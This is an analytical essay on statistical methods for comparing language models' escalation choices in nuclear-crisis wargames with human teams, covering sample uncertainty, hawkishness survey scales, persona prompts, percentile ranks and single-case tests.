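Concern about models centres on the most forceful play, for which there is the least human data. Nine of 97 teams, or about 9 percent, used nuclear weapons in the second crisis. The 95 percent confidence interval for that share is about 5 to 17 percent (using Wilson's method, which suits small counts). Estimating the share to within about two percentage points would take roughly 800 teams.

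Estimates from smaller groups are even less precise. Stanford's 3 of 15 gives an interval of 7 to 45 percent, and the Belfer Center's 1 of 2 gives 9 to 91 percent. None of the 115 teams used nuclear weapons in the first crisis, but the interval still reaches 3 percent, so the true rate may not be zero.

These intervals also assume that the teams are independent draws from one population. Teams at the same site often came from the same institution or event. If that made them play alike, the true uncertainty is larger.

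A small sample can also miss the most forceful teams. If researchers recruit ten teams at random, there is a 60 percent chance that none comes from the most forceful 5 percent of all possible teams. With 48 teams, as in the study by Lamparth and colleagues, the chance is about 9 percent. A model that escalates more than all ten teams in a small study may therefore still be within the human range.

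### Who belongs in the reference group

A mismatch in briefings can change how unusual a model looks. Suppose a model plays the second crisis without the cyber weapon and uses nuclear weapons. Nine percent of all 97 teams did the same, but none of the roughly 47 teams without the cyber weapon did, although the interval for that group reaches about 8 percent.

The choice of people to compare a model with also matters, though it is harder to say how much. A model that ordered an alert in the first crisis would match 15 percent of the youngest teams and 48 percent of the oldest. Combining groups that lean in different directions widens the spread, so a model may look less unusual against the combined group than against a narrow one.

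Researchers disagree about whether the reference group must be experts. *Experiences with SIGNAL* (Whetzel, Fabian and Lakkaraju, 2021) reports that most of the recorded sessions came from paid participants and that about a third of the players were unpaid members of the public. The board-game version drew on more specialised groups. *Experimental wargaming and quantitative analysis* (Lakkaraju and Reddie, 2019) lists 17 games with members and affiliates of the Project on Nuclear Issues, a programme for nuclear-policy professionals, and others at three universities. Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* reports that researchers at the RAND Corporation argued that data from the public were not useful because understanding international conflict takes players with expertise in geopolitics. Andrew Reddie, one of the project's researchers, replied that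 this might be right but was a testable theory for which RAND had no data.

Reddie and Goldblum's results give some support to Reddie's view, since games with more players from national security went nuclear about as often as others. But everyone played the same abstract game, so the results don't show that the public would act like senior officials in a realistic crisis. Experts are the more relevant comparison for a model that might advise officials, whether or not they play differently from the public. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge, though, that their expert sample is skewed towards the United States, so a model that looks typical compared with that sample might look unusual compared with Chinese or Indian officials.

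Some of the spread in a human sample also comes from people who misunderstood the game or did not take it seriously. The designers of SIGNAL saw players ignore the goals, provoke others for fun or use nuclear weapons at random. When Schneider and colleagues compared a virtual version of their wargame with a survey that used the same material, 97.5 percent of wargame players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 percent of survey respondents. If researchers keep careless players in the sample, a careless model will look more normal. If they remove players for being too aggressive, they cut off the tail they want to measure. It is better to exclude people for failing questions about the rules, and to set that standard before looking at how they played.

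Survey answers cannot replace plays of the game. Reddie and Goldblum also ran a survey with scenarios modelled on SIGNAL. Adding the smaller and specialised weapons raised the share of respondents who recommended nuclear use from 33 to 64 percent, but the same change made almost no difference in the game. The survey result also depended on how the outcome was defined, because respondents could recommend several actions and only 15 percent of those with the added weapons ranked a nuclear option first.

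### Why averages are not enough

Even with the right reference group, one needs each team's choices to measure how much teams differed. Schneider and colleagues give rates for five violent actions in the second crisis: special forces operations, air attacks, maritime attacks, invasion and nuclear use. Adding the percentages shows that the average team chose almost exactly three of the five. The spread around that average can't be calculated from the percentages, because it depends on which actions each team combined.

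The published percentages are consistent with a standard deviation as low as about 0.2 or as high as about 1.4 in the number of actions each team chose. The low figure assumes that nearly every team chose three of the five actions. The spread would be widest if the actions were nested, so that every team that used nuclear weapons also invaded, every team that invaded also attacked at sea, and so on. In that case, 12 percent of teams would have chosen none of the actions and 9 percent would have chosen all five.

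If a model chooses every action except nuclear use, four in all, it is more forceful than every human team in the first arrangement, but in the second, 9 percent of the teams are more forceful and another 28 percent are level with it. The same averages are therefore consistent with the model being an outlier or a fairly ordinary hawk. Schneider and colleagues have posted replication files for their study, as have Reddie and Goldblum. If the files list each team's actions, counting them would show which description is right.

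## Militant assertiveness and other scales of hawkishness

Age, education and politics did not predict which SIGNAL games went nuclear. Political psychologists ask about attitudes to force directly, using a survey scale called *militant assertiveness* that measures how far a person favours force as a tool of foreign policy. If the scale predicts escalation, it could help describe what kind of person a model plays like. Among people it predicts escalation only weakly, which limits what anyone can infer from a model's score.

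### Three statements about force

The scale goes back to *Mass Public Decisions on Go to War* (Herrmann, Tetlock and Visser, 1999), which reports a national survey of Americans with five built-in experiments. It distinguished two dispositions: whether a person wants the country to be involved abroad at all, and whether they prefer to assert its interests or accommodate other states. Later researchers call the second militant assertiveness. Both dispositions consistently shaped support for using force, while general liberalism or conservatism did not. Situational factors also mattered, including the US interests at stake, the balance of power and the adversary's apparent motives. Herrmann and Tetlock (1999) made the data public in *Mass Public Decisions About Going to War*.

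A recent short version appears in the *Appendix to Denying the Obvious*, which accompanies a 2024 study in the journal *International Organization*. Respondents say on a five-point scale how far they agree with three statements:

- "The best way to ensure world peace is through American military strength."
- "The use of military force only makes problems worse."
- "Going to war is unfortunate, but sometimes the only solution to international problems."

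Agreeing with the second statement lowers the score. In the study's first experiment, scores averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 1.88. They ranged from −4.34 (most dovish) to 3.42 (most hawkish).

A scale's *reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people, as opposed to chance in how they answered that day. The usual estimate, Cronbach's alpha, depends on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between the answers, *r*:

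alpha = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the answers correlate at 0.4 on average, three items give an alpha of 0.67 and ten items give 0.87. If the three answers count equally, the range and standard deviation of the scores above suggest an alpha between 0.6 and 0.85 for the three-item version. An alpha in that range is adequate for comparing groups but poor for placing one respondent on the scale. With an alpha of 0.7, the margin of error on one person's score is about two points either way, on a scale less than eight points long.

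### What the scale leaves out

*National chauvinism* is the belief that one's own country is better than others. The 2024 study measured it by asking respondents how superior the United States is and how many things about it make them ashamed. National chauvinism doesn't always accompany militant assertiveness, since a person may think their country is the best in the world and still think most wars are foolish.

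*Militant internationalism* is closer to militant assertiveness. Gravelle, Reifler and Scotto (2017) trace it to research from the 1980s and 1990s that found two main dimensions of foreign-policy opinion. The militant dimension concerns the value of force and deterrence, and the cooperative one concerns working with other countries. The dimensions are separate, so a person can favour both a strong military and strong international institutions. Scales of militant internationalism use different items from the three above, so scores on the two aren't interchangeable.

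Asking people whether they are hawks is simpler, but it evidently also measures how much they like the word. In March 2026 YouGov asked half of a sample of 1,107 Americans whether they were more of a "hawk" or a "dove", with a definition of each. The other half saw only the definitions. With the names, 20 percent placed themselves on the hawkish side, compared with 14 percent without them. Among Republicans, the figures were 44 and 21 percent. A model's answer to "Are you a hawk?" could also depend on the word, though not necessarily in the same direction.

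### How well attitudes predict escalation

In the first experiment of the 2024 study, 954 Americans read that ships resembling Iranian naval vessels had sunk two US oil tankers in the Persian Gulf. Half read that Iran denied involvement and half that it claimed responsibility. They rated their support for four responses: public condemnation, sanctions, air strikes on a military base, and war with an invasion. Each respondent's escalation preference is the average of the four ratings, rescaled from 0 to 100. The mean was 55.05 and the standard deviation was 23.80.

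The study used regression, a method that estimates how the outcome changes with one factor while holding the others fixed. Each additional point of militant assertiveness went with 4.556 more points of escalation preference (the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the estimate, was 0.395). To compare this with other measures, one can convert it to standard deviations:

4.556 × 1.88 ÷ 23.80 = 0.36

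A person one standard deviation more hawkish than average therefore had an escalation preference 0.36 standard deviations higher, or about 8.6 points. The figure was 0.32 in a further experiment with Qatar in place of Iran, and 0.35 in another with stronger evidence of Iran's guilt.

National chauvinism has a coefficient of 4.425, almost the same as the one for militant assertiveness, but its converted figure is only 0.09 because chauvinism scores varied much less, with a standard deviation of 0.50.

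Respondents at the 90th percentile of militant assertiveness preferred about 23 points more escalation than those at the 10th. But individuals are hard to predict, since the study's standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 20 points in escalation preference even among people who read the same version of the scenario and gave the same answers on every attitude measured. A one-sentence denial by Iran in the scenario lowered the average preference by 13.7 points, as much as a three-point drop in militant assertiveness, and the effect was about equal for hawks and doves.

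Attitudes predicted escalation preference better than background did. The attitude questions and the denial together account for about 29 percent of the variation in that preference, while age, sex, income, race, education and party account for about 22 percent. The denial alone accounts for roughly 10 percent. The advantage of attitudes may be partly artificial, because respondents answered the militant assertiveness questions after saying what the United States should do, and some may have tried to keep their answers consistent.

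The link between attitudes and escalation could also be stronger or weaker in a wargame than in a survey. Lamparth and colleagues provide indirect evidence that human teams have lasting tendencies. Teams that were aggressive in the first move had a 94 percent chance of being aggressive in the second, compared with 65 percent for teams that began with de-escalation. For GPT-4o, the figures were 100 and 86 percent. A team's first move therefore helps predict its second, but a three-item survey might not have identified the aggressive teams beforehand.

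### State power and real decision-makers

A person's hawkishness can also change with circumstances. *Hawks Become Us* (Pomeroy 2023) used surveys in the United States, China and Russia, and an experiment on Americans, to study the feeling that one's own state is stronger than its rival. That feeling influenced militant attitudes more than personality or moral outlook did, and it made even dovish people more hawkish. This doesn't contradict the tanker experiment, which concerns what militant attitudes predict rather than where they come from. But it means that a score depends on the circumstances in which someone answers. A model may score differently when advising a superpower than when advising a weaker state, so a fair comparison would have people and the model read the same briefing before answering.

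Presidents and their advisers rarely fill in attitude scales, which makes it hard to compare a model with past decision-makers. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, estimated the hawkishness of 1,134 people who spoke in US foreign-policy meetings from Truman's presidency to Reagan's. They took 2,119 responses to a 1976 survey of American foreign-policy attitudes and scored each respondent on fifteen questions. They then fitted a formula that predicted those scores from party, education, military service and other biographical facts, and applied it to the officials.

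Jost and colleagues tested the formula on survey respondents they had not used to fit it, and the predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.53. The formula scored strong hawks too low and strong doves too high. Still, its estimates were related to real decisions. Meetings whose advisers scored 0.1 higher on hawkishness, on a scale from 0 to 1, produced about 35 percent more conflictual decisions towards adversaries, a category that includes sanctions and threats as well as force. The president's own estimated hawkishness had no clear effect once other factors were held fixed.

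A language model would be difficult to add to this group. It has no military service or birth decade to put into the formula. It could answer the fifteen questions directly, but many of them concern the Soviet Union and the Vietnam War, and a model trained on later history would answer with hindsight that nobody had in 1976. Other work might provide better comparisons. *A Framework for Measuring Leaders' Willingness to Use Force* (Carter and Smith, 2020) offers four statistical measures for national leaders, and *Militant internationalism and dogmatism among foreign policy elites* (Zhirkov, 2019) covers Russian elites from 1995 to 2016.

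### Two ways to place a model on the scale

The direct way to apply the scale to a model is to have it answer the items and compare its score with people's. Suppose it scores 1.89, one standard deviation above the human mean. If the scale worked for the model as it does for people, its expected escalation preference in the tanker scenario would be about 64. But individuals scatter around their predicted values by about 20 points, so a preference of 45 or 85 would also be unremarkable.

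The indirect way starts from the model's choices and asks what human score would predict them:

implied score = mean human score + (model's preference − mean human preference) ÷ slope

If the model's escalation preference averages 80, it is 24.95 points above the human mean. Dividing that difference by 4.556 gives an implied militant assertiveness of 5.5, but no respondent scored above 3.42. Yet a preference of 80 is only about one standard deviation above the human mean, so many respondents were at least as willing to escalate.

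The result is extreme because the slope is shallow. The predicted preference rises only from about 35 at the lowest militant assertiveness score in the sample to about 71 at the highest. If preferences follow roughly a bell curve, about 45 percent of respondents had preferences outside that range. The indirect method would give each of them a militant assertiveness score lower or higher than any in the sample.

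It helps to turn the question round and ask how militant the people who prefer that much escalation actually are, on average. Treating 0.36 as the correlation between the two measures gives very different answers:

| Model's escalation preference | Score that predicts this preference | Average score of people with this preference |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 70 | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| 80 | 5.5 | 0.7 |
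| 90 | 7.7 | 1.0 |

The middle column divides the model's distance from the human mean, in standard deviations, by the correlation, and the right-hand column multiplies that distance by the correlation. With a correlation of 1, the two columns would be the same. At 0.36, the score in the middle column is almost eight times as far from the mean as the score in the right-hand column. If the correlation were 0.1, a model whose choices were one standard deviation above the mean would have an implied score in the middle column ten standard deviations above the mean.

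The right-hand column better describes people who choose as the model does, but it is very uncertain. Among people with an escalation preference of 80, about 95 percent would have militant assertiveness scores between −2.7 and 4.2. That range includes committed doves and everyone on the hawkish side of the scale. Running the model a thousand times would not narrow the range, because the uncertainty comes from how loosely people's attitudes are linked to their choices.

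The middle column has further sources of error. Across the 95 percent confidence interval for the slope alone, the implied score for a preference of 80 ranges from 4.7 to 6.6. If the model read only the version of the briefing in which Iran claimed responsibility, the right human mean would be about 62, and the implied score would fall from 5.5 to about 4.0.

The indirect method is safe to use in a more limited way, to give readers a sense of scale. If a model's average preference is 66, we can say that this matches the average preference of people at roughly the 90th percentile of militant assertiveness. The match does not show that the model has a hawk's attitudes or would choose as hawks do in a different crisis.

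### Whether the items work for a model

With the direct method, the items may not measure the same thing in a model as they do in people. The method requires what psychologists call *measurement invariance*, which means that respondents with the same underlying attitude give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. Without it, equal scores can reflect different attitudes.

The condition could fail if a model trained to give balanced answers agreed both that force only makes problems worse and that war is sometimes the only solution. The two answers would largely cancel out and produce a middling score. In a person that score might reflect moderate views, but in the model it could come from a habit of agreeing with reasonable-sounding statements. The item about American military strength is also a problem, because a model playing a Chinese leader could reject it and still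 be very hawkish.

Invariance shouldn't be assumed even among people. Gravelle, Reifler and Scotto note in *The Structure of Foreign Policy Attitudes among Middle Power Publics* that few studies have tested whether the more detailed models of foreign-policy attitudes hold across countries. The usual tests compare how answers to different items correlate within each group, which requires respondents who differ in attitude. Repeated runs of one language model don't provide those differences, so a test would need many different language models.

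Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, tested whether models' questionnaire answers predict the advice they give. They took statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and reworded them as statements about giving advice. From these they built 2,262 everyday dilemmas, each with one option that fitted the statement and one that went against it. They compared 25 models' agreement with the statements to the advice those models gave. For this comparison they used only dilemmas on which fewer than 70 percent of people agreed, so that the models could not simply follow an obvious social norm.

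The models' questionnaire answers predicted their advice poorly. A model's score often failed to predict where it ranked among the other models in its advice, which makes such scores of little use for placing models among people. All 25 models also rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option in more than half of the dilemmas. This contrast is weaker evidence, because a rating of 3 out of 7 doesn't correspond to any particular share of impulsive choices, and people were themselves divided over these dilemmas.

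Some researchers defend questionnaires, and Taubenfeld and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that certain prompting methods can make a model's answers reliable. One could also reply that questionnaires predict people's choices only loosely. With 25 models, a correlation must reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant, so a study of that size would probably miss a true correlation of 0.36, the value in the tanker experiment. But Taubenfeld and colleagues averaged each model's advice over many dilemmas written to match the statements, which should make any real link easier to detect than in a single scenario.

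None of the study's four traits concerns war, and its "assertiveness" means standing up for oneself socially. The study is therefore a reason to distrust a model's militant assertiveness score until someone tests it against the model's play. Such a test would have many models answer the items and then play the same crisis, to see whether the higher scorers escalate more.

### Pacifists and sociopaths

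Researchers can also assign a model an attitude with a *persona prompt*, which tells it to answer as a person with stated traits. If a model escalates more when described as a hawk than as a dove, researchers could vary the description to see which version plays most like the model without a persona.

Lamparth and colleagues tried an extreme form of this by simulating teams of "strict pacifists" and teams of "aggressive sociopaths". The two kinds of team did not differ significantly in their choices in either move for any of the three models. Changing the mix of the players' professional backgrounds, ages and genders made no significant difference either.

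With 80 games for each description, the comparison could have missed a difference of up to about 15 percentage points in how often the teams chose an action, but a cabinet of pacifists and a cabinet of sociopaths should differ by far more than that. The models did respond to other parts of their prompts, since changing the president's priorities had a large effect on how readily GPT-3.5 opened fire. The format may have weakened the personas, because one model simulated all six players and was told to imitate real people. A model that plays one leader with one stated attitude might respond more strongly.

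No one seems to have published a repeat of this wargame test with current models. The nearest recent evidence comes from other tasks. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, gave several models personas defined first by age and gender, then also by education, decision-making style and background. Adding detail moved the models' internal representations of the personas closer together, when it should have made the personas more distinct. In one large Qwen model, the average distance fell from 14.4 to 5.9.

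Bhattacharyya and colleagues also checked whether the demographic groups that disagree most in real life disagree most when a model simulates them. Across political opinions, moral dilemmas and website ratings, the correlations were weak or negative. For GPT-4o's website ratings, the correlation was −0.37, so groups that differed more in reality tended to differ less in the simulation. These personas describe demographic groups and lifestyles, which are much less direct instructions than "strict pacifist", so the results don't rule out that a current model could play a convincing hawk. But they are evidence that a detailed biography may not be enough to produce one. This also matters to researchers who use personas to make a model's runs more varied.

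Researchers would learn more from combining the persona test with the questionnaire than from either alone. They could tell a model it is a hawk or a dove, have it answer the militant assertiveness items, and then have it play the crisis. If the persona changed the model's answers but not its moves in the game, the scale would be measuring how the model talks about force rather than how it uses it.

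## Placing a model at a percentile of human play

Researchers can place a model among human players without an attitude scale by counting how many people played less forcefully than the model did in the same game. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to make sure that the people and the model faced the same problem, and to know how far to trust a count based on a few dozen teams.

### Counting the teams below

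If *B* of *N* human teams scored below the model and *T* tied with it, then

percentile rank = 100 × (*B* + *T*/2) ÷ *N*

Before calculating the model's percentile, researchers need to give the people and the model the same briefing, options and rules, score both the same way, and settle on one reference group. If they choose the group after seeing the model's scores, they can pick one that makes the model look normal or alarming.

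Even the order in which actions are listed can affect a model's choices. Bin Tareaf (2026) tested twelve models in five social and economic games in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points. A rank measured with one order could therefore be badly wrong for the other.

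Opponents also complicate the comparison. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Bin Tareaf had each model play both roles, so a model that made generous offers might never have to respond to a low one. To see how all the models responded to the same offers, Bin Tareaf also gave them a fixed series of nine, from 10 to 50 points out of 100. A scripted adversary would serve the same purpose in a wargame.

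A yes-or-no score gives the coarsest ranks. In the second crisis of the International Crisis Wargame, 9 of 97 teams used nuclear weapons. If a model uses them in one play, it ranks above 88 teams and ties with 9. Counting half of the tied teams as below it gives a rank of 100 × (88 + 4.5) ÷ 97 = 95.4, but that is only a convention, and the ties cover the whole range from 90.7 to 100. A model that doesn't use nuclear weapons ranks at 45.4, with ties from 0 to 90.7. These are the only two possible ranks, so a report would be clearer if it said that a model that used nuclear weapons did what 9 percent of teams did.

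A finer score could remove the ties, for example by separating a strike on a warship from an attack on a city. Adding teams would not remove them, but it would reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only a sample of the teams that might have played. The 95 percent interval for the share of teams using nuclear weapons is about 5 to 17 percent, so the rank of 95.4 has an interval of about 92 to 98. That is the rank of a single play, and because each team played the second crisis only once, the same count cannot rank a model's rate of nuclear use over many runs.

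Suppose a model's graded score is higher than 43 of 48 human teams' scores and ties with none. Its percentile rank is 89.6, and Wilson's method gives an interval of roughly 78 to 95, so the model might be more forceful than anywhere from about four in five to nineteen in twenty of all possible teams. With 480 teams and the same proportion below the model, the interval would be about 87 to 92. Running the model more often would not narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from sampling only some of the possible human teams.

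Lamparth and colleagues' 48 teams played eight versions of the game between them. If six teams played the model's version and the model scored above them all, the interval for its percentile would run from 61 to 100. Combining versions that differ only in the AI system's accuracy or the crew's training would give about 24 teams for each of China's two postures. Combining the postures as well would be hard to defend, because posture changed what people chose.

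A percentile rank also doesn't show how far apart scores are. If every human team stopped at all-out conventional war, which is 100 on Payne's ladder, models that scored 125 and 1000 would both be at the 100th percentile.

### One model against a small group

Neuropsychologists have a similar problem. They may want to know whether a patient's memory score is abnormal when they have tested only ten or twenty healthy people, known as *controls*. In 1998 Crawford and Howell proposed a test for this situation:

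t = (*x* − *M*) ÷ (*s* × √((*n* + 1)/*n*))

Here *x* is the patient's score, *M* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the controls' scores, and *n* is the number of controls. The denominator accounts for two reasons an ordinary person's score would differ from *M*. Individuals vary, with a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of *s*², and *M* is only an estimate of the population mean, with a variance of *s*²/*n*. The denominator is the square root of the sum of these variances, *s*²(*n* + 1)/*n*.

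Researchers compare the result with a *t distribution* with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than a normal curve because a small group gives only a rough estimate of *s*. Without these corrections, they would divide the patient's distance from the mean by *s* and call anything beyond 1.96 abnormal. That rule is meant to flag 5 percent of ordinary people, but it flags about 15 percent with five controls and 9 percent with ten.

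Crawford and Garthwaite, in *Single case research in neuropsychology*, examined five t-tests that researchers had used to compare one patient with controls. Three were the same test in different forms, and that test produced false alarms even more often than the uncorrected rule. Crawford and Howell's method was one of the other two.

When the method is applied to a wargame, the model is the patient and the human teams are the controls. The table uses the two invented groups of ten teams from earlier, one tightly bunched and one split, both with a mean of 20. The model's twenty runs have a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 1. The single-case test uses a score of 30 for the model, while the ordinary two-sample t-test compares the averages of the twenty runs and the ten teams. The percentages show how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large.

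| Human teams | Percentile rank of a score of 30 | Single-case test | Two-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunched, from 16 to 24 | 100 | t = 3.7 (0.5%) | t = 11.8 (under 0.1%) |
| Split, 8 to 12 and 28 to 32 | 75 | t = 0.9 (39%) | t = 3.0 (1.6%) |

Both tests show a difference for the bunched teams. For the split teams, the two-sample test shows a significant difference in averages, but a score of 30 is not unusual by the single-case test, which estimates that about 80 percent of such teams would score lower. This is close to the rank of 75 obtained by counting.

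The tests give different results because the human spread enters the two-sample test only as *s*²/*n*, which shrinks as more teams play. With 48 teams and unlimited model runs, the two-sample test becomes significant once the model's average is 0.29 standard deviations above the human mean, which is only the 61st percentile on a bell curve.

Most people would fail such a test too. If the spread among 48 teams came entirely from lasting differences between them, and one more ordinary team played the game hundreds of times, there would be about a 77 percent chance that its average differed significantly from the average of the 48. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* reports that judges picked GPT-4.5, when it had a persona prompt, as the human significantly more often than they picked real people. The paper points out that this need not mean the model was distinguishable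 from people, because two real people would also differ in how often judges chose them.

The single-case test assumes that human scores follow a bell curve, and one extreme team can distort its result. In the earlier example of nine teams at 100 on Payne's ladder and one at 1000, a model that scores 800 gets a t of only 2.0, which is not significant with ten teams.

The probability that a model ranks highest doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution of scores. If the model were one more draw from the same population as the *n* human teams, its chance of scoring highest would be 1 in *n* + 1, or 9 percent with ten teams and 2 percent with 48.

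### Several measures at once

Two teams can have the same escalation score and very different plans, so researchers may want to place a model on many measures together. Suppose there are 21 measures, as many as there are actions in Lamparth and colleagues' game. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that they are independent and follow a bell curve, and that each is standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among people. A player's distance from the overall mean is

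distance = √(*z*₁² + *z*₂² + … + *z*₂₁²)

where each *z* is the player's score on one measure. Each square averages 1, so the sum averages 21, and a typical person is about √21, or 4.6, standard deviations from the mean. About 95 percent of people are between 3.2 and 6.0 away, and only about one in 50,000 is within 2. A model that matched the human mean on every measure would be at the 50th percentile 21 times over, and almost nobody would play like it.

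Checking each measure for extreme scores leads to the opposite mistake. An ordinary player has a 66 percent chance of falling outside the middle 95 percent on at least one of the 21 measures, so we should expect one extreme result.

The US Air Force learned in the 1950s how rare it is to be average in every way. Daniels (1952), in *The "Average Man"?*, examined the body measurements of 4,063 flying personnel, using ten dimensions that matter for clothing. Daniels counted a man as approximately average on a dimension if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, which took in roughly the middle quarter to third of the men on most dimensions. Daniels then removed everyone who was not average on the first dimension, then the second, and so on:

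| Dimension added | Men still average on every dimension so far |
|---|---|
| Height | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 |
| Sleeve length | 143 |
| Crotch height | 73 |
| Torso circumference | 28 |
| Hip circumference | 12 |
| Neck circumference | 6 |
| Waist circumference | 3 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 |
| Crotch length | 0 |

Body measurements are somewhat correlated; for example, tall men tend to have long arms. If the ten measurements had been independent, only about 6 men would have been left after five steps, instead of 28. Even so, nobody passed all ten. Daniels also checked 100 measurements of one of the last two men, and only 62 were in the middle 40 percent of the population.

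Actions in a wargame also tend to occur together. A team that invades will probably order air attacks as well, and counting both as separate evidence exaggerates how unusual the team is. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this by using the correlations between measures among human players. But 21 measures have 210 pairwise correlations, far too many to estimate well from 48 teams.

A simpler approach for yes-or-no actions is to count how many of the 21 choices differ between two plans. Each human team's score is the number of differences between its plan and the most similar plan from another human team. The model's score is the number of differences between its plan and the most similar human plan, and it can be ranked among the teams' scores. A very high score would mean that the model's plan is unlike any human team's.

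Being unusually close to every team is also a warning sign. If 70 percent of teams agree on each choice, independently of the other choices, a model that always sides with the majority will differ from a human team on an average of 6.3 of the 21 choices, while two human teams will differ on an average of 8.8. But only about one team in 1,800 would make the same 21 choices as the model.

### Chatbots among 108,314 people

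Economists placed chatbots within human distributions before anyone did so with wargames. In *A Turing Test*, published in *PNAS* in February 2024, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave versions of ChatGPT a personality questionnaire and six economic games, with thirty sessions for each role in a game. Their human data came from 19,719 people who had taken the questionnaire and 88,595 who had played the games, most of them college and high school students.

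The questionnaire measured the "Big Five" personality traits. The table shows the percentage of people each chatbot outscored:

| Trait | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 53.4 | 49.4 |
| Neuroticism | 41.3 | 45.4 |
| Agreeableness | 32.4 | 17.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 62.7 | 47.1 |
| Openness | 37.9 | 5.0 |

Mei and colleagues note that both chatbots are within the human range. Daniels's result suggests also checking how close ChatGPT-4 was to the middle on all five traits at once. The first column shows that it was never more than 17.6 points from the 50th percentile. If the traits were independent, only about one person in 185 would be that close on all five. The true share is probably higher because the traits correlate somewhat, but ChatGPT-4 still seems to have been more average than most people.

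For the games, Mei and colleagues devised a "Turing test" with no human judges. They compared a randomly drawn chatbot choice with a randomly drawn human choice, and the one more common among people won. Averaged over the games, ChatGPT-4 won 45 percent of these contests and lost 31 percent, with the rest tied. ChatGPT-3 won 30 percent and lost 45 percent. Two randomly chosen people would win equally often, so ChatGPT-4's choices were more typical than a random person's. Santa Fe Institute's *A test of AI personalities and behavior* describes GPT-4 as "statistically indistinguishable from humans".

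That summary hides some large differences. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses whether to cooperate or to defect, which means putting their own gain first. ChatGPT-4 cooperated in 91.7 percent of sessions, while 45.1 percent of people did. A player wins a contest only by defecting when the other cooperates, so ChatGPT-4 won about 4 percent of contests against people (0.083 × 0.451) and lost 50.3 percent.

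ChatGPT-4 did very badly by this measure, although nearly half the people also made its usual choice, which was to cooperate. The model cooperated much more often than people did. If cooperating counts as the higher score, that choice has a percentile rank of 77, with ties from 55 to 100.

A high win rate can also be misleading. Suppose 40 percent of people choose A, 30 percent B, 20 percent C and 10 percent D. A random person beats another random person 35 percent of the time. A model that always chooses A wins 60 percent of its contests and never loses, even though 60 percent of people choose something else. Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a judge who knew how such a model behaved could identify it by its consistency.

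They also treat the chatbots' narrower spread as uninformative in itself, since it comes from repeated sessions with one model.

Newer models show the same pattern. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, had eight current language models play five of the same games, fifty times in each role. Several won more often than people do against one another. Saxena and colleagues attribute this to the models' answers clustering around the most common human answer.

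The study also tested *decision models*, which assign a probability to each option on a list instead of writing text. To compare whole distributions, it measured how far a model's answers would have to move along the scale to reproduce the human distribution. In 79 of 80 comparisons, the leading decision models were significantly closer to the human distribution than the language models. Yet every language model had a higher win rate than the leading decision models, so which kind of system is more "human" depends on the measure.

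Bin Tareaf's comparison is stricter but has a different weakness. None of the twelve models' cooperation rates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma fell within the human range of 20 to 50 percent, but that is the range of averages from published studies, and individuals vary much more than study averages do. If 40 percent of people always cooperated and the rest never did, most studies of 100 people would report averages between 30 and 50 percent, even though no individual's rate would be in that range. A model that always cooperated would then behave like 40 percent of people. The result shows that the models differ from average human behaviour in this game, but it can't place them at a percentile of human players.

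None of these games involves war, and ChatGPT-4's generosity with small sums is a poor guide to how it would treat an invading neighbour. They serve here as worked examples. Mei and colleagues reported the percentage of humans a model outscored on personality traits, but no published study appears to have done the same for a wargame.

### Does model play tell us anything about people?

Panda and Reddie think games among models treat wargaming as a search for the best strategy, which they consider a category error. For them, much of a wargame's value lies in how and why players decide, which is why the debrief matters so much.

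League and Dawson accept that games played only by models reveal much more about the models than about human war, but they dispute that this puts such games outside wargaming. They expect people and AI systems to make future decisions together, so they propose widening the definition of wargames from the study of human cognition to the study of "decision-maker cognition". They also suggest comparing AI play with human play to find out whether models play like people, rather than to validate the AI's moves.

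A percentile rank fits that last purpose. Panda and Reddie's objection would apply if someone used the rank to draw conclusions about people, for example by replacing a team of officials in the next game with a model at the 50th percentile.

League and Dawson worry that repeated runs of one model are like weighing a steak over and over with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Detecting the bias requires a standard outside the model, and ranking the model against a human reference group provides one.

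Panda and Reddie's emphasis on how and why players decide is harder to dismiss, because a model and a person can reach the same score for different reasons. Panda and Reddie suspect that models escalate partly because the writing on nuclear strategy they learned from covers threats and resolve much more than backing down. A human team may reach the same score after arguing about the adversary's intentions. League and Dawson report something similar from their Napoleonic wargames, in which the AI player for France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation in the game. In a game that followed history closely, that player might have matched many human players.

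Researchers can test for this by changing a fact that matters to people, such as China's posture in Lamparth and colleagues' game, and ranking the model again. If the model kept choosing the same plan while people adjusted theirs, its rank would shift between the two versions, and a rank from either version alone would be misleading. A model that stayed near the same percentile in both would be responding to the change about as much as people do, though its reasons could differ from theirs.

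### Rank, safety and good judgement

A high percentile means that a model played more forcefully than most of the reference group. A percentile alone doesn't show whether the model is dangerous or safe. In the second crisis of the International Crisis Wargame, 81 percent of teams put their nuclear forces on alert, so a model that did the same would be ordinary, whether or not a government should want that advice.

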